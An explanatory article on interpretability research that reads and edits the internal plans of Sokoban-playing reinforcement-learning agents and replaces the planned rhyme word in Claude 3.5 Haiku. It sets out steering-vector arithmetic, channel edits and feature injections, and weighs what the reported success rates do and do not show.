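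When the researchers decoded every square at once, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few passes, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows switched to a different route. The decoded plans also became more accurate while the agent waited, which would explain why waiting helps. In all these tests, the researchers only read the agent's plans and did not change them directly.

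### How an edit shifts the probe's readings

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues used the probe's own vectors as steering vectors. If g is the 32 activations at a square and w_k is the probe's vector for the value k, such as "right", the edit is

g′ = g + αw_k

with α set to 1 in their main experiments. The probe's score for any value j was l_j = w_j·g, so after the edit it is

l′_j = w_j·(g + αw_k) = l_j + α(w_j·w_k)

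The edit always raises the score for the intended value k, by α|w_k|². It changes the score for every other value j by α times the dot product of w_j and w_k. This change is zero if the two vectors are at right angles, but if they point in similar directions, the edit also raises the score for j substantially.

Suppose a square had only two activations, with g = (0, 1), and the probe had these three vectors, each of length 1:

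- right: (1, 0)
- up: (0.8, 0.6)
- never: (0, 1)

The vectors for "right" and "up" have a dot product of 0.8. An experimenter adds the vector for "right" at increasing strength:

| α | Score for right | Score for up | Score for never | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | up |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | up |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 1 | right |

At moderate strength, an edit meant to make the probe output "right" makes it output "up". The probe outputs "right" only when the strength α exceeds 3, which may push the first activation far outside its normal range. If the vector for "up" were (0, 0.6), its score would stay at 0.6 as α increased, and the probe would output "right" once α passed 1.

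The same formula applies between the two kinds of probe. Adding a box vector shifts the readings for the agent's path by α times the overlap between the two probes' vectors, so editing a box's route can also disturb the agent's planned path.

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a good editing vector either. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Adding the same vector u to all five of its vectors changes every score by the same amount, u·g, so the predictions stay the same. But the edit becomes α(w_k + u), which may affect the network quite differently. Training produces one of these equivalent probes for reasons unrelated to editing.

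Taufeeque and colleagues used an edit that avoids the overlap problem. They chose a value s for the intended score and made the smallest change to the activations that would reach it. For a single vector, that change is

g′ = g + (s − w_k·g) w_k / |w_k|²

Taking the dot product of both sides with w_k gives exactly s. The edit also set the scores for the other four values to zero, so that raising "right" couldn't also raise "up". This controls the probe's scores, but the rest of the network may respond to parts of the activations that the probe doesn't measure.

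### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested their edit on levels with a short route and a long one. In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without the edit, the agent takes the short route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting them, so the 200 levels per type are not all independent tests.

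The edit had two parts. The *short-route* part added the "never" vector to the squares along the short route at every step of the episode. The *directional* part added a vector pointing along the long route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the experimenters added this vector to the first square of the long route at every step until the agent stepped onto that square. In Box-Shortcut levels, they added it to the fourth box's starting square at every step until the agent pushed the box off.

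An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. They used five trained and five random probes for each layer and edited one layer at a time. The table gives the average success rates, with the standard deviation across the five probes in brackets.

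| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | Agent-Shortcut, random probes | Box-Shortcut, trained probes | Box-Shortcut, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

These edits are far more reliable than any in the maze experiments, even though the success criterion is stricter. The agent has to take the long route and then finish the level, so a success rate of 98.8% also means that the edit hardly ever prevented the agent from finishing these levels.

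The random probes did surprisingly well, with an average success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points. For five success rates to vary that much around that average, at least one must be above two-thirds, so at least one set of random vectors sent the agent the long way round in most of the Agent-Shortcut levels. This is probably because the levels offer only two routes. Anything that disrupts the agent's record of the short route leaves the long one as the best remaining option, and adding a random vector to every square of the short route at every step may well do that. The trained vectors did much better on average and gave nearly the same result each time, but part of their success may also come from disruption that isn't specific to the meaning of "never".

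The clearest result was for Box-Shortcut levels at layer 3, where the trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones 4.1%. At layer 1 the rates were closer, at 56.2% and 31.5%.

Specificity is harder to judge. In Box-Shortcut levels the other three boxes are already beside their targets, so solving the level shows only that the agent could still make a few easy pushes. An edit that damaged the plans for distant boxes could pass this test.

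### Strength, extra arrows and the "never" marks

Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with different values of the edit strength, α. The edit changed the plan too little to matter when α was too low, and success fell again when α was too high, which they attribute to activations going off-distribution. They also varied the number of squares marked along the long route, from none to three. Marking more squares helped when α was low and did harm when it was high. The total size of the change seems to matter, so a strength tuned on one square may not suit three.

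Agents with other designs needed different settings. The researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by 4 to get their results with a DRC agent that had nine layers and made one pass per move, and with a network that had no memory.

When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks and used only arrows, the edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger in Agent-Shortcut levels than in Box-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", but plans box routes more by extending arrows. The layout of the levels could also contribute. In a Box-Shortcut level, the arrow is on the box itself, and once the agent has pushed the box towards the long route, it may have to walk round to the other side to undo the push. In an Agent-Shortcut level, an agent that has taken one step down the long path can turn back.

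Much of the method's success in changing the agent's own path depends on closing off the other route. To control the agent this way, someone would need to know which route it would otherwise take and mark every square of it. That is easy in a level built with two routes but harder in an ordinary one.

### Levels the agent can't solve without waiting

Many kinds of damage make agents worse, so making an agent take a worse route is a limited test. Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent better. They built 200 *Cutoff* levels, again from 25 designs, on the same principle as the corridor levels described above. The agent starts close to the box at the entrance, and the tempting push blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of the 200 levels without waiting, but it solved the vast majority when it waited long enough.

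The researchers replaced the waiting with an edit. They tried three versions:

- **Agent-only:** an arrow on the target at the corridor entrance, marking that the agent will step onto that square on its way in.
- **Box-only:** an arrow on the box at the entrance, marking that the agent will push it out of the way.
- **Agent-and-box:** both arrows.

The researchers repeated the edit on every internal pass until the agent moved the box at the entrance, after which it had to finish the level without help. They used no "never" marks. At suitable layers and strengths, the edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. General disruption does not easily explain this, because the agent had to make the right first push and then complete the puzzle.

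The best layer depended on the edit. At layer 2, agent-only edits were highly successful, but box-only edits did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, box-only edits worked much better than agent-only ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If it does, an arrow into the corridor at layer 2 would lead it to detect that pushing the box onto the entrance would block its path. They chose this interpretation after seeing the results.

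The edits failed at layer 2 even though the box plan is easiest to read there. The F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for the box probe's five values average 0.93 at layer 2 and 0.87 at each of the other layers. Layer 2 was also not the best place to edit in the Box-Shortcut levels. Similarly, in the agent with nine layers, box edits worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. The researchers explain this by saying that the agent holds its box plan in several layers but changes it in only one. Probe accuracy can narrow down which layers to try, but finding the right one requires testing edits.

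### A new plan or a push?

An edit could change the agent's behaviour without changing its plan. The memory feeds into the choice of action, so a vector for "right" might simply make the agent more likely to move right.

The agent-only edit in the Cutoff levels is good evidence against this. It marks a square that the agent will enter later, but it changes the push the agent makes before getting there. The arrow doesn't specify where the box should go, so it can help only if the network infers that the box must not end up on the marked square. The "never" marks in the Shortcut levels also lie ahead of the agent and affect its choice at the fork before it reaches them.

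Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan during the edits. In their examples, after four steps with the edit in place, the arrows traced the long route instead of the short one. Arrows also appeared along parts of the long route that nobody had edited, which is what one would expect if the network had started from the edit and planned the rest itself. The readings on the edited squares are not evidence of a new plan, because the formula for l′_j already implies that they will shift.

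But these are a few illustrated levels, and by four steps the edit may have merely pushed the agent onto the long route, where it made a new plan from its new position. The decoded arrows would then look much the same. A better test would hold the agent still with the edit in place and check whether the long route appears before the first move.

In the Shortcut levels, the experimenters kept the "never" marks in place throughout the episode, so the agent may have kept restoring the short route while the edit kept erasing it. If they had rewritten a stored plan once and the agent had then followed the new plan, that would have been stronger evidence that the edit had replaced the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues saw something like this restoration in their own agent. When they stopped applying an edit that favoured a worse plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it, but when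 two plans were equally good, an edit could lock the agent into one of them.

Their main experiment shows how much the handcrafted levels matter. They edited the agent's memory at individual steps of difficult levels from a standard collection and counted how often its behaviour changed as intended. They report that only their more precise edit had any effect on these levels.

| Record edited | Average over the alternative directions | At least one alternative direction works |
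|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The right-hand column counts a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. This fairly tests whether the record influences the agent, since some of the alternatives would make the level unsolvable. It is a less useful measure of control, because someone who wants a box to go left gains nothing if the agent will only push it up.

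The figure of 7.1% is far below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The two experiments used different agents, probes and definitions of success, so the gap has no single cause. But Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the agent or box and did not mark the preferred route as "never". In the Shortcut levels, leaving out those marks was the change that hurt the agent edits most. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that editing one square leaves contradictory information on the others, which could make the network malfunction.

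They also noticed that box edits seemed to work only when the new direction didn't lead to an obvious dead end. If pushing a box against a wall would leave it stuck, the agent tended not to do so, even after the edit. This makes the agent harder to control, but it is further evidence that the edit changes a plan. If the edit directly changed the next action instead, its effect would not depend on what happened to the box afterwards.

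These experiments rely on an unusually convenient network. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* notes that the agent's memory has the same grid layout as the game, which makes it especially well suited to planning in Sokoban. Experimenters can also use this layout to work out where to edit the memory. The probes' vectors were still not ideal for these edits. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that such probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the agent's behaviour.

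## Writing directly into the channels that store the Sokoban plan

A probe for "right" combines activations from many channels, so an edit that uses the probe's vector changes many channels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found signs that this mixing was unnecessary, because single channels predicted the agent's next action about as well as probes trained on all the channels. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express activations as a small number of readable features, but every feature they could interpret was already present in an individual channel.

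Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected the same network's channels one by one in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), which they presented at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. If one channel stores "a box will leave this square to the right", an experimenter can write that move into the plan without changing the other channels.

### One direction per channel

The researchers watched the 96 channels of the network's memory during play, guessed what each one recorded, and sorted them into groups.

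| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's square, in the channel for its next move |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The whole board, in the channel for the next move |
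| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. Some of them mark a move with a strongly negative activation instead of a positive one, and in many the map is offset from the board by a square or two. An experimenter has to correct for both, or the edit will erase an arrow or put it on the wrong square.

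Sometimes the plan has two boxes crossing the same square at different times, the first going right and the second going down. The network stores moves in separate channels for the short term (up to about 10 steps ahead) and the long term (about 10 to 50). Until the first box has moved, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, and the second move is stored in a long-term channel. The suppression then stops, and the second move passes into the short-term "down" channel. An edit therefore has to go into the channel that matches both the direction and the timing of the move.

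### How routes grow and compete

The network keeps processing whatever an experimenter writes into these channels. It does this with *kernels*, small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies identically at every square.

When a level begins, the network places short pieces of route at the boxes and targets. *Plan-extension kernels* lengthen them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some kernels extend a route in a straight line and others add a turn. The straight ones have larger weights, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop the growth. If a route runs into a wall, the negative number can spread back along it through the same kernels and erase its last few steps, so that another branch can grow.

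When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45, and that each update multiplies a channel's activation by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other's. The values become 0.525 and 0.425, then 0.575 and 0.375, and after four updates, 0.875 and 0.075. The gap doubles each time, so a small lead soon determines which direction prevails. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

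The size of an activation therefore both records a move and determines how well that move competes with others. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this size to the value function of a classical search program, the part that scores each option. Experimenters can strengthen a route by increasing its activations, but a large increase can also make a bad route win.

### Erasing what the channels remember

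Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by replacing the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from an empty memory and the previous board alone. The channels still held whatever the network could compute in one step, but nothing it had built up over earlier steps.

Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check whether the larger drop was due only to the larger number of channels, the researchers also tried 37 path channels chosen at random. The solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times the drop from the 37 non-path channels, so the number of channels can't explain most of the difference.

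This is good evidence that the network relies on what it has stored in the path channels. But erasing any useful memory would hurt performance, so it isn't evidence that the stored information is a plan. To test whether it is a plan, the experimenters had to change the stored information and see whether the network's behaviour changed to match.

### Overwriting the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues collected 10,000 steps from the network on standard levels and edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent change its next move. An edit succeeded if the agent took any alternative move. They compare these results with the best-case scores of their 2024 probes, which also allowed any alternative direction.

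| What the edit changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% (±0.2) |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% (±0.4) |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% (±1.9) |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% (±2.1) |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% (±2.1) |
| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7% (±0.7) |

For boxes, writing into the channels is only 3.8 percentage points better than using a probe, which is not much more than either margin of error. The tests also differed a little, since the probe study used the hardest set of levels and did not count a new direction as a success if it led to an obvious dead end. For the agent's own path, the improvement is much larger, from 20.7% to 53.2%, and the differences between the tests probably can't account for it.

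The agent-movement channels still score well below the others. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that their test also included other steps. The network's weights fit this explanation. A kernel copies "down" from a box channel into an agent channel one square higher, where the agent must stand to push the box down. While the agent is pushing, the box's path determines the agent's. Scoring the edit only on steps without a push would test the explanation directly, and the figure for those steps could be well above 53.2%.

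None of these scores measures how often an experimenter can get a particular move. If an edit can be tried in three directions and at least one works in 86.3% of cases, the average success rate for a single direction could be anywhere from 29% to 86%. Some of the successes may also come from disrupting the original move, which can be enough to pass a test that accepts any other move. There is no control for this in which the same change goes into randomly chosen channels.

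Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also tried to edit something closer to a goal. One probe identified the target where the agent would next put a box, with an F1 score of 54.3%, and another identified the box it would move next, with an F1 score of 74.2%. Edits with the target probe worked 4.6% of the time on average, and those with the box probe only 5.5%, even though the box probe was slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe. In this network, it seems much easier to change where a box goes next than to change which box the agent moves next or which target it fills next.

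### The next action is not the plan

Edits to the eight next-action channels have the highest scores in the table, but they are the weakest evidence that anyone has edited a plan, because these channels come late in the network's computation and hold only the next move. Box routes feed into the agent's path, the grid next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the pooled channels spread that move across the whole board. The last layers of the network then convert it into an action.

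If the agent's route leads right and an experimenter writes "left" into the pooled channels for one step, the agent steps left. The edit doesn't change the plan, because the path channels still contain the route to the right, so the agent should turn around and go back on the next step.

A network that never planned would also need some activations that determine its next move, and overwriting those would work just as well. The 99.7% result therefore supports the team's account of how the network turns its plan into an action, but it has almost no bearing on whether the network has a plan.

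Edits to the box-movement channels are more informative because these channels predict pushes far in advance, but the experimenters checked only the next move. An arrow written on the box that the agent is about to push could pass directly to the output without changing the rest of the stored route. Better evidence that the edit changed the plan would be a change in some later move, new arrows on squares that nobody had edited, or a new route that lasted after the edit ended.

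Two small levels in the 2024 study illustrate the last of these. In one, the agent could reach a box by two equally good paths. Without intervention, it took three steps right, came back and went left. When the experimenters wrote one of the paths into its memory on the first step, it followed that path without turning back. In the other level, which was almost empty, they wrote in a box's moves for the first four steps. The agent made those four pushes, then abandoned the rest of their route and took a shorter one.

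Competition between routes may explain the difference. The network keeps extending routes from the boxes and targets at every step, so once an edit stops, a better route can form again and displace the worse one. If two routes are equally good, a small early advantage is enough for one to suppress the other permanently. A brief edit would therefore be enough to decide between similar routes, but keeping the agent on a clearly worse plan would require continual editing. Two levels are far too few to establish this, but it fits the team's report that the agent usually returned to a better plan when they stopped intervening.

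#### Why the success rates don't match up with those for whole levels

These scores are not directly comparable to the rates in the shortcut levels of Bush and colleagues, who trained a different agent, kept their edits in place over many steps, and counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. Taufeeque and colleagues made edits at single steps in standard levels and checked only whether the next move changed.

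Success rates for single edited moves and for whole levels can't be converted into each other. If a new route required 20 separately edited moves, each with an independent 86.3% chance of success, the route would succeed about 5% of the time (0.863²⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if the route depended on a single choice at a fork, one successful edit might be enough. We therefore can't use the difference between 86.3% and any of the whole-level rates to judge whether channels or probes are the better tool. The comparison with the 2024 probes is fairer because both sets of edits were made to the same network.

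### Changing how the network plans

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their knowledge of the kernels to interfere with how routes grow and compete. These experiments intervene more deeply in planning than the next-action edits do, but most of them cover very few levels.

The first experiment tested backtracking. In a 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall, negative activation spread from the wall back along the route, and another branch replaced it. When the experimenters forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the original route persisted and the network planned a path straight through the wall. They then tested steps from 512 levels in which an arrow had faded by more than half after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute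 the lower figure to negative activations having other functions in short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding dead ends.

This is the best-supported edit to the network's dynamics, and its outcome is hard to explain as a general push towards some action. But the follow-up measured activations, not moves. It also removed something the network needs, which is easier than improving its planning.

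To test the competition between routes, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one down then right and the other right then down. Normally both appear at first, and "down" soon wins because its channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly. When they set the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the network as unable to select a plan after this change. A useful next step would be to raise the self-reinforcing weight for "right" above that for "down" and see whether the choice flips. If it did, experimenters could control the decision, whereas cutting the connections only prevents it.

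#### Making the longer path win

Another experiment did change which route won. The agent normally prefers short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the path channels of a number for route length that an experimenter could edit to change this preference. They suspected that the shorter route usually wins because the network extends routes one square at a time, so a short one joins up first.

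The researchers built one level with two routes from a box to a target, of lengths 13 and 7, and wrote most of both routes into the network's memory before it started. When they left two squares of each route unfilled, the longer route won. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation and suppressed the other. When they left three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter unfilled, the shorter one won.

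This experiment comes closer to editing a plan than any of the interventions scored in the table. The experimenters wrote to memory only once, the network completed what they had written, and its own selection process determined the result. The second starting state is a good control because the two states differ by a single square of route. But the experiment covers only one level with two starting states, and the experimenters had to supply nearly all of both routes.

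#### Stronger kernels for bigger boards

The network learned on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and fails on some much larger ones because its plans fade. On a 40-by-40 board, a route can't extend more than about 10 to 15 squares before its activation fades. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by a constant. They tested this on two level designs, each in several sizes. One requires moving the boxes through long zig-zag lanes, and the other is the level they had used to study backtracking.

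| Level design | Original network | Kernels multiplied by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag lanes | Solves up to 15-by-15 | Solves up to 25-by-25 |
| Backtracking level | Solves 20-by-20, fails at 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 | Solves up to 40-by-40 |

A larger multiplier can extend routes even further, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that it can also make the network brittle. With a multiplier of 1.4, the network got stuck on the 40-by-40 level.

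A calculation shows why only a narrow range of multipliers might work. Suppose each new square of a route has 0.8 times the activation of the last. After 20 squares, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, remains. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves 44% after 20 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activation grows with distance until something else limits it. Wrong routes then no longer fade either. In the team's example at 1.4, the plan looped, the network could not backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

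The researchers also scaled all the kernels that carry the memory forward, including those outside the path channels, so the edit was less targeted than "stronger plan-extension kernels" suggests. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. Either the other channels help long routes to grow in a way nobody has explained, or the balance between the two groups matters.

The network's usual output layers can't handle larger boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe from the 2024 study, which has 135 parameters and agrees with the original layers 77.9% of the time. The system that solved the 40-by-40 level was therefore the network's planning core with a new output stage. This doesn't weaken the evidence about planning, and arguably strengthens it. But the appendix gives no solve rate for the scaled network on ordinary 10-by-10 levels, so it is unclear how much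 the change hurts performance there.

### What the channel labels leave out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. In one table they describe these channels as not very useful, but elsewhere they write that the channels are sometimes important and seem to be used on harder levels. The 10.5% loss from erasing the memory of the non-path channels is consistent with the second description but doesn't confirm it, because that group also includes the entity and next-action channels, which the experiment did not test separately from the unlabeled ones.

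The labels they did assign are incomplete as well. When they used a linear model to predict each channel's activations from the board, the agent's next action and the future moves of the boxes and the agent in all four directions, the correlation averaged 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since a linear model can't capture a route that is still developing or one that the network has rejected. Even so, overwriting a channel with what its label implies may also erase information the label doesn't cover.

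They also don't know when the network will switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change its plan. This limits control, because even an experimenter who can write a move into the plan can't always predict how the network will respond.

The basic structure seems to recur across training runs. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and searched them with an automated version of their labelling method. They found short-term and long-term path channels and similar plan-extension kernels in all four, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most. The automated method is imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% for finding the box and agent channels. The replication covered only the channels and weights, so the edit scores and the demonstrations on larger boards still come from a single network.

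## Replacing the planned rhyme word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model has no grid like the Sokoban agent's that experimenters can use to decide where to make an edit. If it plans, its plan concerns words it hasn't written yet, and it isn't obvious where to find that plan in its activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found what seem to be planned rhyme words inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They then replaced those words to see how the model's lines would change.

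### Why a couplet tests for planning

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not require the model to choose a word in advance.

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in a particular sound. A model could improvise by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, though by then the earlier words may have ruled out every rhyme. Or it could plan by choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads up to it. The finished couplet can look the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), had set out to show that the model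 didn't plan.

A model that chooses the rhyme word before writing the line has to store it while it writes. Claude is a transformer with two main kinds of layers. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the activations at a single token, and attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at a token don't change as more text is added after it, so a word stored at the end of the first line remains available throughout the second.

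### The transcoder and the graph

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, unlike many of the Sokoban network's channels. The team therefore trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, an auxiliary model that imitates the MLP layers using parts that are easier to interpret, called *features*. It has 30 million features, but only a few are active at any token. Many represent one recognisable thing, such as a word, and the researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of any later MLP layer.

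The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers measure the gap between its output and the real one and add it back as an *error node*. The totals then match those of the original model, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed.

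The researchers can then draw an *attribution graph*, which traces how features led to a particular output. Each node is an active feature, and each edge shows how much one feature adds to the input of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for words rhyming with "it" has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of a "rabbit" feature. The edge between them then has a strength of 0.6. The researchers work backwards from the output, remove the nodes and edges that contribute little, and group related features by hand.

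The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns, which is a serious gap for poems because a plan stored at one token can reach a later token only through attention. The graph can show what information arrived at the later token, but not why attention moved it there. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had the model name the opposite of "small" in French. They found that a crucial step worked by changing the attention patterns, so their method couldn't detect it.

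The graph also describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers use it to form hypotheses, which they test by editing the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the edits, so they couldn't fit these choices to the results.

### From "rabbit" to "habit"

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at every step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the newline token that ends the first line. If the model had been improvising, the graph should instead have shown features for the rhyme and the subject coming together at the end of the second line.

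The word "it" activated features for its rhyming sound, which activated features for possible endings to the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These features were active at the newline position, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to "say rabbit" features at the end of the line, which made the model more likely to output "rabbit".

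The researchers tested this account by editing the features at the newline position. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", its other candidate. When they injected a "green" feature found in a different poem, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". They estimated the probabilities of the final words from 500 samples per experiment, which keeps the margin of error below five percentage points, but only for this one couplet.

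The switch to "habit" is the more informative result. Damage to the model might well have stopped it from outputting "rabbit", but would be unlikely to produce the exact alternative shown in the graph. The result also resembles the competition between routes in Sokoban, where weakening one route lets another take over.

The model used "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". This suggests that rhyme mainly affects which candidate the model chooses at the start of the line, and that the model doesn't reject a planned word at the end if it fails to rhyme. Alternatively, the model might have such a check, and a strong enough injection might override it. The Sokoban agent often returned to a better plan when an edit stopped, but here the edited newline activations remain available to every later token, so the edit in effect continues for the whole line.

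### The words before the rhyme

The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself. If the newline features affected only the last word, replacing them would still change the rhyme, but the words before it would stay the same. The features would then store a future output without guiding the steps towards it, so they would not meet the definition of a plan used by Bush and colleagues.

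Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the newline position promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and those features promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

They saw similar changes when they injected "green" or "rabbit" into other poems. These are the line endings from four examples that they present as successes:

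| Last word of the first line | Second line, no edit | "Green" injected | "Rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | the peaceful night | verdant green | a lone white rabbit |
| fall | enchanting us all | wet and green | like a timid hare |
| delight | a bibliophile's might | vibrant and green | bounce like a rabbit |
| Claude | never flawed | helpful and green | chat like a rabbit |

The grammar changes to suit the planned word. Three of the "green" lines put another adjective and the word "and" before "green", while three of the "rabbit" lines use a comparison with "like a", as the graph for the original couplet would suggest. If the model wrote its usual line and then had to end on "green", it would often produce nonsense.

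The injected feature might produce some of these results by making the whole line about rabbits. That would make words like "bounce" and "rabbit" more likely without the model choosing one to lead to the other. The line that ends in "hare" suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word. But a change of topic alone would put "rabbit" earlier in some lines, and in these examples the animal always comes last. Counting how often "rabbit" appears early in the line across a large sample would help distinguish planning from a change of topic.

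### A sample of 25 poems

The four examples come from a test on a random sample of 25 poems. Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" and report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem-word pair is one case, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

This is a more demanding test than the one for the Sokoban channels, where any change of move counted as a success. With a vocabulary of many thousands of words, the model would hardly ever end these lines with "rabbit" or "green" on its own or after a random disturbance. The 70% success rate is therefore good evidence that the edit has a specific effect. It doesn't measure how good the lines are, and most of the successes probably lose the rhyme. That hardly affects the evidence for planning, but it is a substantial side effect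 for someone who wants a rhyming poem with a different ending.

They don't say how strong the injections in this sample were. In a separate experiment that made the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to set the injected features to six times their normal activation, and the edit began to work at about four times. They call this strength "unnatural". To introduce the method, they use a question about state capitals and suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation. This goes further than ablation, since features are normally zero or positive. Activations edited this strongly are off-distribution, like the value of +5.5 in the maze network.

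The sample also doesn't show how often the model plans when nobody edits it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. If the 25 poems were typical, about half would have had no detectable plan. Since injection worked in 70% of cases, it would then have worked in some poems with no detectable plan, and these would make up at least about 20% of all cases. Injecting a word shows that the model can follow a plan placed at the newline position, but not that it normally puts one there. The evidence that it does comes from suppressing "rabbit", which the researchers report in detail for only one couplet.

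### Moving the edit to other tokens

In another test on the "grab it" couplet, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at a single token position, repeating this for different positions and measuring the effect on the last word. The edit worked only at the newline.

This control is useful because it shows that injecting the "green" feature doesn't push the model towards saying "green" regardless of position. The feature seems to work as a plan only at the position the model uses for planning. The suppression half of the test is less informative because the "rabbit" and "habit" planning features were active only at the newline, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere.

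The result doesn't prove that the whole plan is stored at the newline token. The researchers could edit only what the transcoder had captured, so a second copy might exist in the error nodes or in features they hadn't recognised. The result also comes from one couplet and one model, and later researchers dispute whether the newline position plays this role in other models.

### Limits of the method

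Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain cases, and call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

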